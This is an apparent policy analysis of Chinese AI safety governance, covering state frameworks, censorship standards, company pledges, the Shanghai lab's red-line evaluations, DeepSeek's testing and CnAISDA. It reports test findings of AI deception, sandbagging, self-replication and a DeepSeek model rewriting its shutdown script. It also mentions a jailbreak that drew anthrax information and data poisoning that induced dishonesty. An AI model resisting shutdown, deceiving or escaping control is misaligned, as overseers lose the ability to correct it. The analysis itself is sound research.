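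Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support center, said that China needed to fill gaps in routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio, carried his comments. Wang's center helped draft the framework, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). His admission may not show sincere concern, because agencies everywhere publicize gaps that they want funding to fill.

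Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for domestic use, partly because of when the CAC released it. It came out at China Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented a different AI initiative. TC260 released version 3.0 at the same annual event in Jinan. But the drafters also had foreign readers in mind. Each version has an official English translation, and the latest one promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization. Guo's answer about bioweapons also shows how quickly the foreign ministry can use a domestic document in diplomacy.

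The Party leadership had asked for an AI safety supervision system at its Third Plenum in July 2024, in a passage that Sheehan reads as being about large-scale threats to public safety. It is hard to tell what the leaders themselves meant by this. Version 2.0 later introduced a governing principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated research institute, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, China Daily (2025) reported. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, Xi's first known warning specifically about loss of control of AI came ten months later, in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. The experts at TC260 were therefore not just repeating his words.

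Xi probably took some of his language from TC260. In that speech he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which are terms from TC260's classification. A contributor to DigiChina sees this as a hint that he may be concerned about flaws in how developers design models, but doubts that China's leaders share the international worry about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. The speech then influenced version 3.0, which has nearly the same list of measures that Xi had called for: laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as quoted by MIRI. Drafters in Beijing copy a leader's phrases whatever they believe, so that part of the new text adds little evidence of real concern.

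The frameworks also support the idea that the Chinese officials in Geneva saw chips as part of AI safety. In both the 2024 and 2026 versions, TC260 lists export controls as a safety risk because they could cut Chinese developers off from chips, software and tools. Chinese experts evidently also use this broad definition of AI safety when they write for each other.

A new working group could produce stricter standards. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that China had created a group on technical standards for AI safety in early 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou had argued in July 2024 that AI research urgently needed to shift toward safety, and Sheehan considers his laboratory one of the more safety-minded organizations in China. Choosing Zhou suggests that the group is meant to achieve something. But the group works on *anquan*, which means both safety and security,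 so it could easily focus on data security or content, and Zhou can't make a standard binding by himself. Whether the group writes tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether regulators then require them, will be much better evidence than his appointment.

### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards. One of these, a security standard for generative AI, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values," which include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security (Colville, China Media Project, July 2025).

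Developers must filter their training data and then test whether the model gives acceptable answers. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, or about 65 per risk if spread evenly. The questions must cover every type of output and every language the service supports, and developers must update them at least once a month. The three frameworks are much less specific about bioweapons and loss of control.

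The official wording covers more than its reasonable tone suggests. Sample questions found by Colville, which a key body in the drafting process had helped write, treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. Colville and his colleagues then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend cultural exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and responded that the government was working hard to preserve the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model suggested some programs, along with praise for the government's efforts.

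Colville was replying to Western writers who thought that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging, including Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Much of the optimism rested on a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of them also had input into the CAC's standards, so Colville infers that the standards are a fair guide to what the signatories meant by safety. The inference is convincing about the companies' main legal worry but less convincing about everything they meant, since a company can fear both the censors and criminal misuse of its model. Colville also notes that some of the 31 risks match international standards.

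He also argues that an authoritarian state's use of AI to manipulate information and shape opinion is a catastrophic risk in its own right. Some AI safety researchers would agree. A dictatorship that AI made permanent would do enormous harm, but the CAC helps to create that danger, so it can't be evidence that Chinese officials fear AI-enabled mass death or an AI that nobody controls.

State security minister Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay put political security first among six AI risks, which also fits poorly with the view that China is sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk. The essay appeared in a CAC journal for a domestic audience, so by that test it is as good evidence of sincere views as the frameworks are.

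The order of Chen's list is weaker evidence of his priorities than it seems. Party doctrine has treated political security as the foundation of national security since 2014, and a security minister would begin there whatever his subject. The same applies to the standard, which puts "core socialist values" first. The apparent omission of loss of control from Chen's essay is more interesting, because he is a minister and the framework's writers are mostly technical experts. If their priorities conflicted, his would probably prevail. But Xi outranks them all, and he had publicly raised loss of control two months earlier.

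### Control first

According to Sheehan, the Party deals with a new information technology in three stages, "control, harness, govern". It first gets political speech under control, then uses the technology to upgrade the economy, and finally deals with the other harms. He told ChinaTalk that the control phase for the internet ran from about 2012 to 2014. The authorities cracked down on popular bloggers and made people legally liable for posts that others had shared 500 times. They then launched Internet Plus, a campaign to encourage online business. Later, they passed laws on cybersecurity and personal data and carried out a broad crackdown on technology companies.

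In Sheehan's account, the control phase for AI lasted from 2021 to 2023, with rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. China is now harnessing the technology through a campaign called AI+, and he thinks the governing phase is just beginning. The first major rule of that phase, which the government completed in April 2026, addresses addiction to humanlike chatbots and their effects on minors.

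If Sheehan is right, binding rules on catastrophic risk would normally come late, so their absence in 2026 is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Gewirtz drew a similar lesson from the internet companies. Beijing left them alone for years as long as they censored, then moved against the whole sector over financial, social and political risks. He expects the same with AI. But one earlier case is a weak basis for a forecast, and the risks differ. China could wait until years after online payments became popular to regulate them, but a government that expected AI to cause a catastrophe would have good reason to act sooner.

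In a September 2026 analysis for SCSP, Channing Lee describes the current Chinese debate as one between control and speed, whereas she says Americans argue over safety and speed. Her description fits the split between China's regulators and its economic ministries quite well. Someone who wants to slow a model's release because it could help make a virus has no obvious side to join in that debate.

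Lee's contrast oversimplifies both countries. It fits American companies, scientists and the public better than the federal government, whose senior officials were mocking AI safety in 2025. In China, control and safety overlap on one catastrophic risk in particular. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The Party doesn't tolerate independent newspapers, so it is unlikely to be relaxed about AI that acts independently. Its fear would be partly selfish, but it would still be a fear of losing control of AI.

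There is no such overlap on biological weapons. A chatbot can follow the Party line completely and still explain how to grow anthrax, as Colville's later experiment with the grandmother trick suggests. If officials think mainly in terms of control, they should take loss of control more seriously than misuse by a lone criminal. Their recent statements tend to fit this, since Xi's warning and the most vivid passage in version 3.0 are both about loss of control.

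### Whether censorship helps or hinders

Political control and preventing catastrophe require many of the same tools. Developers can filter weapons data out of a training set much as they filter out political material. A bank of 2,000 test questions can include 200 about pathogens. Most important, the CAC can already keep a model off the market, a power that a government would want if it became frightened of AI.

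Colville reports that two scientists who had input into the standards had also coauthored a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He presents this as a reason for caution, but it also means that people who know the research on catastrophic risk are involved in the process. Li Yangchun, of the institute that helped draft version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks, according to 央广网. This system could detect dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden opinions.

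In practice, the two goals still compete for companies' time. Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, partly because companies that must meet so many official requirements don't add voluntary tests. He says the American government has historically required little of its companies, and they have put more effort into tests of their own.

Censorship also removes a source of pressure on the government. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet in China's public debate about AI to government control rather than public consent. In the United States, worried parents, researchers who resign and hostile journalists all make it harder for officials to forget about AI risks. Chinese experts can warn the government through advisory committees, as Zhou does, but they can't easily go to the public if the government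 ignores them.

China already makes developers test finished chatbots for remarks about Taiwan, so cost is a poor excuse for not also requiring tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons. A government that thinks it is behind in AI has an understandable reason not to cap the size of its models, but much less reason not to add these tests. TC260 first wrote about AI and biological weapons in September 2024, and two years later a CAC official was still describing routine tests of guardrails as a gap. This suggests that catastrophic risk is a low priority for the government. It doesn't prove that nobody is worried, since TC260 can write a standard but can't make the CAC enforce it.

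Even a well-run filing system would address only some of the danger, because it applies when a company launches a model. Launch is a good time to check whether a chatbot will give users instructions for making nerve gas. A check at launch is less useful for open models because, as version 3.0 concedes, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can fix every copy. It may also come too late to catch a loss of control. TC260's boxed passage describes models that broke out during tests, and developers run many of their tests before there is any product to file. At that stage, usually only the company's own engineers could notice a breakout.

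## Safety pledges and testing by Chinese AI companies and laboratories

Usually only a developer can see what a model does before launch, so it matters what Chinese companies have agreed to look for. On December 24, 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed six safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is closely involved in the alliance, so the companies could assume at least part of the government approved.

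### The pledge and its Seoul model

The commitments resemble those that 16 companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) noticed that some of the wording was identical and concluded that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The table compares the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) with the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

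| Chinese commitment | What the companies promise | Closest Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk management | Appoint a safety leader and team, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and take appropriate measures for open-source projects | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept within them |
| II. Testing | Red-team models (attack them to find faults) before each release or update, and check their reasoning and their performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Assess severe risks before and during training and before deployment |
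| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and protect users' privacy | No close counterpart |
| IV. Infrastructure | Test systems for security holes and prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased models from theft |
| V. Transparency | Tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks | Publish a safety framework, and share more detail with governments |
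| VI. Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society |

The biggest difference, shown in the first row, is that companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to decide in advance how much danger would be too much and to stop if they couldn't get below that level, while those that signed the Chinese text agreed to set a "realistic" baseline, which could mean almost anything. The Chinese testing clause mentions education and law but not weapons or hacking, so a developer could satisfy it by checking whether its chatbot gives sound legal advice. The Chinese text mentions loss of control only as a subject for research.

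The Chinese pledge covers open-source releases, a Chinese specialty, but leaves out red lines. Singer suggests that the drafters omitted them because Beijing wanted to look supportive of AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. His reason for taking the pledge seriously is that an earlier pledge by the same alliance, based on recommendations from 2019 and 2020, helped lay the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

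The signatories were open about wanting a good reputation. Their preamble calls such commitments "key to earning the trust of the global community". We would expect this if the pledges were diplomacy, but a company that feared its own models might write the same sentence. As the China Media Project argued, many signatories also had political content in mind when they promised safety.

After the ceremony, CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by March 15, 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. These requests were unlikely to impress anyone abroad, so they are some evidence, and better evidence than the ceremony, that CAICT wanted the companies to act on the pledge.

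CAICT and several partners reissued the commitments on July 26, 2025, at a meeting that CnAISDA hosted during the Shanghai AI conference. They added a seventh promise, about international cooperation and spreading the benefits of AI, and rewrote the sixth as a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The new text was stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control, because it dropped the phrase about "uncontrollable elements." AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, by then China's most famous AI company, did not sign this time.

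DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although Singer reports that the organizers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.ai joined on February 7, 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, according to MLex (2025). The three Chinese signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining when they would hold a model back. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that none of them had kept its promises.

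### Yellow lines and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the first detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI. They published it in July 2025 and have since issued a second version.

The central idea comes from an earlier paper by the laboratory, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to a line on a graph along which safety and capability rise together. A *red line* is an outcome nobody should accept, and a *yellow line* is an early warning that a model's abilities are approaching it. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter checks. The paper borrows openly from abroad, presenting this approach as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's.

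The researchers place the lines by considering three things together: where people will use the model and who can oversee it (the deployment environment), who or what might cause the harm (the threat source), and what the model can do (the enabling capability). For example, a model that can correct mistakes in virus experiments is much more dangerous if a terrorist group can run it on its own computers than if a hospital uses it under supervision.

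The analysis puts each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. Developers may release a green model and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red one means suspending development, deployment or both. The 17 companies' pledge did not include this kind of stopping rule.

The laboratory then applied the framework to 18 models. Nine were American, eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one was French. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the results:

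| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Breaking into practice servers, and turning a software flaw into a working attack without help | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, and refusal of dangerous requests | Most models might be yellow; the tests couldn't rule it out |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of other models through conversation | Most models were yellow |
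| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on a test | Most were green, but some reasoning models were yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the assigned goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself, with everything needed to run, to another machine | Most were green, but some reasoning models were yellow |
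| Collusion | Several AI agents cooperating in fraud | No zone assigned |

No model reached a red zone, so the framework didn't require anyone to stop anything. But the researchers found that newer models tended to have lower safety scores on hacking, persuasion and collusion, and they reported this for Chinese models as well as foreign ones.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. It expanded the test of autonomous hacking to 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and medium ones but failed those that required long planning, and rarely recovered from a first mistake.

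The team also found that contaminating between 1 and 5 percent of a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. A new training method reduced how much persuasion shifted models' opinions by up to 62 percent. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents had learned unsafe shortcuts from their own accumulated experience.

The update covered five of the seven risks. It left out biology and chemistry, even though the first report had been least certain about them. The hacking results are also outdated, since Anthropic's Mythos alarmed governments a few months later.

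This technical work takes time and skill, and much of it would not interest diplomats. One co-author is Zhou Bowen, whose working group on safety standards could bring the tests into Chinese regulation. Other state-backed scientists are doing similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests from a Beijing institute, and Zeng Yi is a co-author.

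### Jack Clark's claim and the compliance record

The laboratory's 2025 report impressed Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." According to AI Frontiers, he saw the findings as a sign that Chinese evaluators were increasingly studying the same risks as American and British ones and using similar methods. The Shanghai team had used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI safety institute.

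Clark was right about these researchers. Their list, which includes deception, self-replication and deliberate failure on tests, could have come from a laboratory in London or San Francisco. But he wrote about "China" using evidence from one institute that doesn't depend on selling a chatbot. According to the reply in AI Frontiers, which is about companies, none of the Chinese signatories had met their Seoul commitments, and the country's safety research as a whole was far less mature than America's. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that Chinese scientists shared Western fears in 2025 but Chinese companies had not yet done much about them.

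The companies' record has improved since then. As Thorbecke reported, half of the ten leading developers published some safety results with a model over the past year. In November 2026, 21 months after the Paris summit, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) finally put its name to a framework, together with Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that because a developer can never take such a model back, it should set off its warnings at a lower level of capability than it would for a model it controls. They also add a fourth consideration to the original three, how well society could withstand the harm.

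The framework leaves out loss of control because its drafters found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That choice is debatable, since a company can switch off a misbehaving model on its own servers but not copies on other people's. The framework gives sensible advice to open-weight developers in general, but Zhipu, which helped write it, does not say there which of its own models it would refuse to release.

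### DeepSeek's testing record

DeepSeek matters more than most companies because so many people download its models. In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, cited a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly tested its systems for frontier risks. The newspaper's anonymous sources did not say when the tests took place or what they covered.

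Seven months later, DeepSeek released V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its model card (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the architecture, license, intended uses and how the company protects personal data, but it has no safety evaluation or section on risks. In December 2024, DeepSeek had promised to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or similar texts, and the model card was the obvious place to do so.

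The omission doesn't prove that DeepSeek ran no tests, since the company is secretive about other things too. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it a zero for disclosure of the main public datasets behind its models. But when a company offers a model for download without publishing test results, outsiders have to find any dangers after release.

In October 2026 a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), released the following month and funded by DeepSeek, is the most thorough public test of a DeepSeek model so far. It compares the August version of V4 Pro with its April predecessor, with Chinese models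 from Zhipu and Moonshot, and with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested (hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control). It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

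DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards were the bigger problem. When testers adapted their attacks to get around them, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails on DeepSeek's service recovered between 18 and 47 points, depending on the risk. With these guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. In tests of whether it would accept being shut down, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12 percent with them.

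Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, and it might behave better or worse in real use. Concordia AI and DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. A company that wanted only good publicity would have been foolish to accept those terms, so the report is a modest sign that DeepSeek takes safety seriously.

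### A release policy that disappeared

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it would withhold a model's weights. The policy names four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model approved for DeepSeek's own website needs a separate approval before anyone can download it. For that approval, DeepSeek tests the model as a downloader would get it, without the guardrails of its online service.

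The policy sorts models into three levels, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026):

- **L1:** The model is weaker in the risk area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release it after routine checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats that open-weight model but trails the frontier. DeepSeek must first analyze how close it comes to the red lines, which it takes from the Shanghai framework.
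- **L3:** The model has reached the frontier. DeepSeek will not release the weights unless the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety.

In principle, the L3 rule could make DeepSeek give up something it values, the free downloads that made it famous. But the levels rate a model's danger relative to competing models, not against a fixed threshold. If another company released an open-weight model that could help design a pathogen, DeepSeek could classify a slightly weaker one as L1. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the second model would add little to the harm the first already made possible. However, each L2 release lets later models from any company be more dangerous and still count as L1. By Concordia AI's findings, V4 Pro 0813 would be L1 in every area, so the policy wouldn't have delayed its release.

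观察者网 reported on December 4 that DeepSeek had removed the policy from its website, after people online had begun asking whether the company was giving up on open models. Copies saved by users survive. DeepSeek might have posted the text too early or wanted to revise it after the online reaction, or an official might have objected. No public evidence favors any of these explanations. The policy could have tied DeepSeek's hands in Fearon's sense, but it lasted barely a day.

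Much of this record also involves Concordia AI. It cowrote the Shanghai framework and the one with Zhipu, tested DeepSeek's model, and supplied half the authorship of the red lines in DeepSeek's policy. Thorbecke's figures on Chinese developers also come from Concordia. This does not discredit the work, but five encouraging documents involving the same small organization are weaker evidence of a national change of mind than five from separate sources.

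### Why Chinese companies publish less

The shortage of computing power caused by US export controls doesn't explain much of the missing safety work, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. A hacking benchmark built by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, has 285 challenges, which a company that can train a model of V4's size should be able to run. Long experiments with teams of agents take more computing, and a company short of chips might reasonably skip some of them, but it could still write down a threshold in advance, which takes no chips.

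Heavy content rules are a better explanation because, as Sheehan has argued, they leave companies less inclined to add voluntary tests. Chang and Hsiao add that Beijing's caution about AI risks encourages companies to keep their findings private. Either pressure could explain why DeepSeek withheld the results of its reported frontier risk tests in 2025. But the content rules were still in force in November 2026, when DeepSeek allowed Concordia AI to publish an unflattering report, so something else must have changed.

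The most convincing explanation for the silence is that Chinese models were weaker. DeepSeek's developers put V4 "3 to 6 months behind" the best models, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes a gap that felt larger. A developer that is behind can tell itself that any serious danger will show up in an American model first. That excuse weakens as its models improve, which would fit the timing of DeepSeek's new interest in outside testing. But it was already a poor excuse for silence in April 2026. A model six months behind the frontier was by then much more capable than the ones American companies were testing for weapons risks in 2024, and those companies could still withdraw their models afterwards.

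European law may also have influenced DeepSeek's policy. The policy's four risk areas closely match those that the EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to assess, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term for them. The headings of the V4 model card follow the code's documentation form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no Chinese company among the code's signatories as of December 2025, but the law behind the code applies to anyone who offers such models in Europe. If DeepSeek wrote its policy partly for EU regulators, the policy is weaker evidence that the company fears these risks, and almost no evidence of the Chinese government's views.

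### How American companies have kept their promises

American companies have published much more, though they haven't kept all their promises either. AI Frontiers calls compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' frameworks differ in where they set their thresholds, how often they test, and what they would do when a model exceeds one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these documents. It gave one framework two zeros, one for excluding risks such as loss of control without justification and the other for having no plan to search for unknown dangers.

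OpenAI had promised to publish a safety report with every significant new model. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research without a report, even though the product gave the public its first access to the full o3 model. DeepSeek had a similar lapse with V4, but outsiders could at least compare OpenAI's lapse with its other safety reports.

The US government's tests of Chinese models also have mixed motives. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and criticized the Chinese models' security. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI ran the tests because President Trump's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and it listed the models' censorship as a possible national security risk. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that American officials also invoke AI safety when dealing with political content and competition. The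 security flaws may still be real, and Concordia AI found similar ones a year later while working for DeepSeek.

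## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The American and British governments have institutes that employ people to test AI models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA, which describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes, had no testers and apparently no employees when a group of Chinese experts introduced it in Paris on February 11, 2025. But several of those experts had been warning about catastrophic risk for years. The case is therefore useful for examining the motives of Chinese scientists and Chinese officials separately.

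### How the experts got their institute

The fullest history is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. It traces the idea for the association to a few scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s and later found allies abroad. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence American statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint warning in Oxford at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Andrew Yao helped found.

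Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at Bletchley shortly afterwards, and some of the Chinese experts began to want one too. In June 2024, on an AI safety panel at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research center, several Chinese panelists responding to the American physicist Max Tegmark were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute. A month later, the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision gave them some encouragement.

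Several groups then competed for the role. New organizations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. Zeng Yi moved especially quickly, announcing a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and showing a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a UN speech that September. He also became head of a municipal safety institute in Beijing. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the eight bodies that formed CnAISDA, and neither the Beijing institute nor a similar one in Shanghai is among them. However, the institute where Zeng is a professor is a member, and CnAISDA's Chinese name matches the one on his slide.

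This scramble doesn't look like a show planned by China's leaders. If they had badly wanted an institute to present to foreigners, they could have picked one of the bidders before the international network of safety institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of the network's ten initial members, although experts from Chinese institutions attended some of the meetings. DigiChina's contributors heard three guesses about why China wasn't a member: friction in the Chinese bureaucracy, organizers who preferred like-minded countries, and Chinese officials who feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

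Being left out of the network gave Beijing a motive for having an institute, apart from any fear of AI. Geopolitechs, whose author went to the Paris summit, reports that the Chinese delegation thought Washington was using the network to set testing standards among Western countries and exclude China. If governments were going to discuss frontier AI through their safety institutes, China needed one to take part.

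At the launch, Xue Lan said that CnAISDA brought together Chinese expertise to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and would represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported his remarks in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The organizers' theme was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Tegmark warned the audience about uncontrolled systems, while the director of an industry ministry laboratory described how AI was helping agriculture, business and healthcare. The emphasis on applications was odd for the launch of a safety institute, though the whole Paris summit had shifted its focus from safety to opportunity.

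### A network based at Tsinghua

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The other members are Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these, CAICT, helped organize the Chinese companies' safety pledge. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a more surprising choice because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the semiconductor industry association, and does some work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support or represent the development side of the field.

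The government avoided choosing a winner by admitting most of the contenders. Geopolitechs was more critical in early 2025. It called CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and suggested that the arrangement might simply show that Chinese safety researchers had no common leadership and that the government had not decided what it wanted.

It was also unclear which part of the government supported CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues suggested in June 2025 that it might be the planning ministry. A month later Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at that ministry, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes as the first such confirmation by an official. Huo's statement doesn't prove that the planning ministry is the sponsor. If it is, CnAISDA answers to officials whose main job is to spread AI through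 the economy and who would be unlikely to give it the power to hold back a Chinese model.

### What the founding document asks for

The organizers shared a founding document in Paris, and Singer and colleagues published its six proposals in English and Chinese. The proposals cover a global governance framework, misuse, severe risks, information sharing, technical cooperation and help for countries with less developed AI.

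The most striking language is in the proposal on severe risks. The English version calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Setting a threshold means deciding in advance how much danger is too much, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory did with its yellow lines. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) of such systems, which a government could provide by issuing an alert whenever it saw fit, without having set a threshold.

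Careless translation explains the differences between the English and Chinese versions better than a plan to deceive anyone by promising more to foreigners than to a Chinese audience. The proposal on technical cooperation promises more in Chinese. The English version has panels of experts identify and assess AI risks worldwide, and the Chinese version also has them carry out tests (测试). The drafters condemn the manipulation of public opinion in English but only false information in Chinese. They kept "catastrophic or existential" in both languages, and they included both versions in a document for an event abroad.

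The proposal on a global framework was bolder but attracted less attention. It calls for the international community to keep track of the most advanced AI systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Taken literally, this is a problem for the open models that Chinese companies are known for, since nobody can recall them once they are released. Yet in her op-ed about the launch, Fu Ying defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. The founders of CnAISDA either had not worked out how to curb a dangerous open model or did not expect a Chinese company to release one.

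All six proposals address governments, scientists or the world in general. None commits CnAISDA to testing a model, and none asks anything of Chinese developers in particular. An organization with no real concern about catastrophic risk could therefore have issued the same text. The text is, however, more explicit about catastrophe than the earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for risk-based testing and human control of AI.

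### What the leading figures have said and risked

Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, has given some of the bluntest warnings. In July 2024, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Yao also runs an elite undergraduate program at Tsinghua whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups, so a slowdown would hurt many of his former students. He was much milder at the Paris launch, where he praised DeepSeek's low-cost innovation and referred in general terms to "risks and challenges".

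Xue advises the State Council and runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In 2021, he chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it called for AI to remain under human control. He and Yao also warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" in a 2024 *Science* article they coauthored. Xue works on international governance, so he gains more from a Chinese safety institute than Yao does, which is a reason for some caution about his motives. However, his 2021 work came two years before any government had such an institute.

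Fu is the hardest of the four to judge. She spent her career presenting China to foreigners and rose to vice minister of foreign affairs. She became CnAISDA's main public champion, though its website did not mention her. In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included making AI safe and controllable, but almost any official could endorse that. Her signature on the Shanghai Consensus, an IDAIS statement from July 2025, is better evidence of real concern. In it, Fu, Yao, Xue and their foreign colleagues warned that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", and said that some existing systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

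Zeng has been the most consistent. He had already signed the 2023 call for a pause and warned the Security Council about extinction. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. On the same panel, Xue talked about fragmented international agreements.

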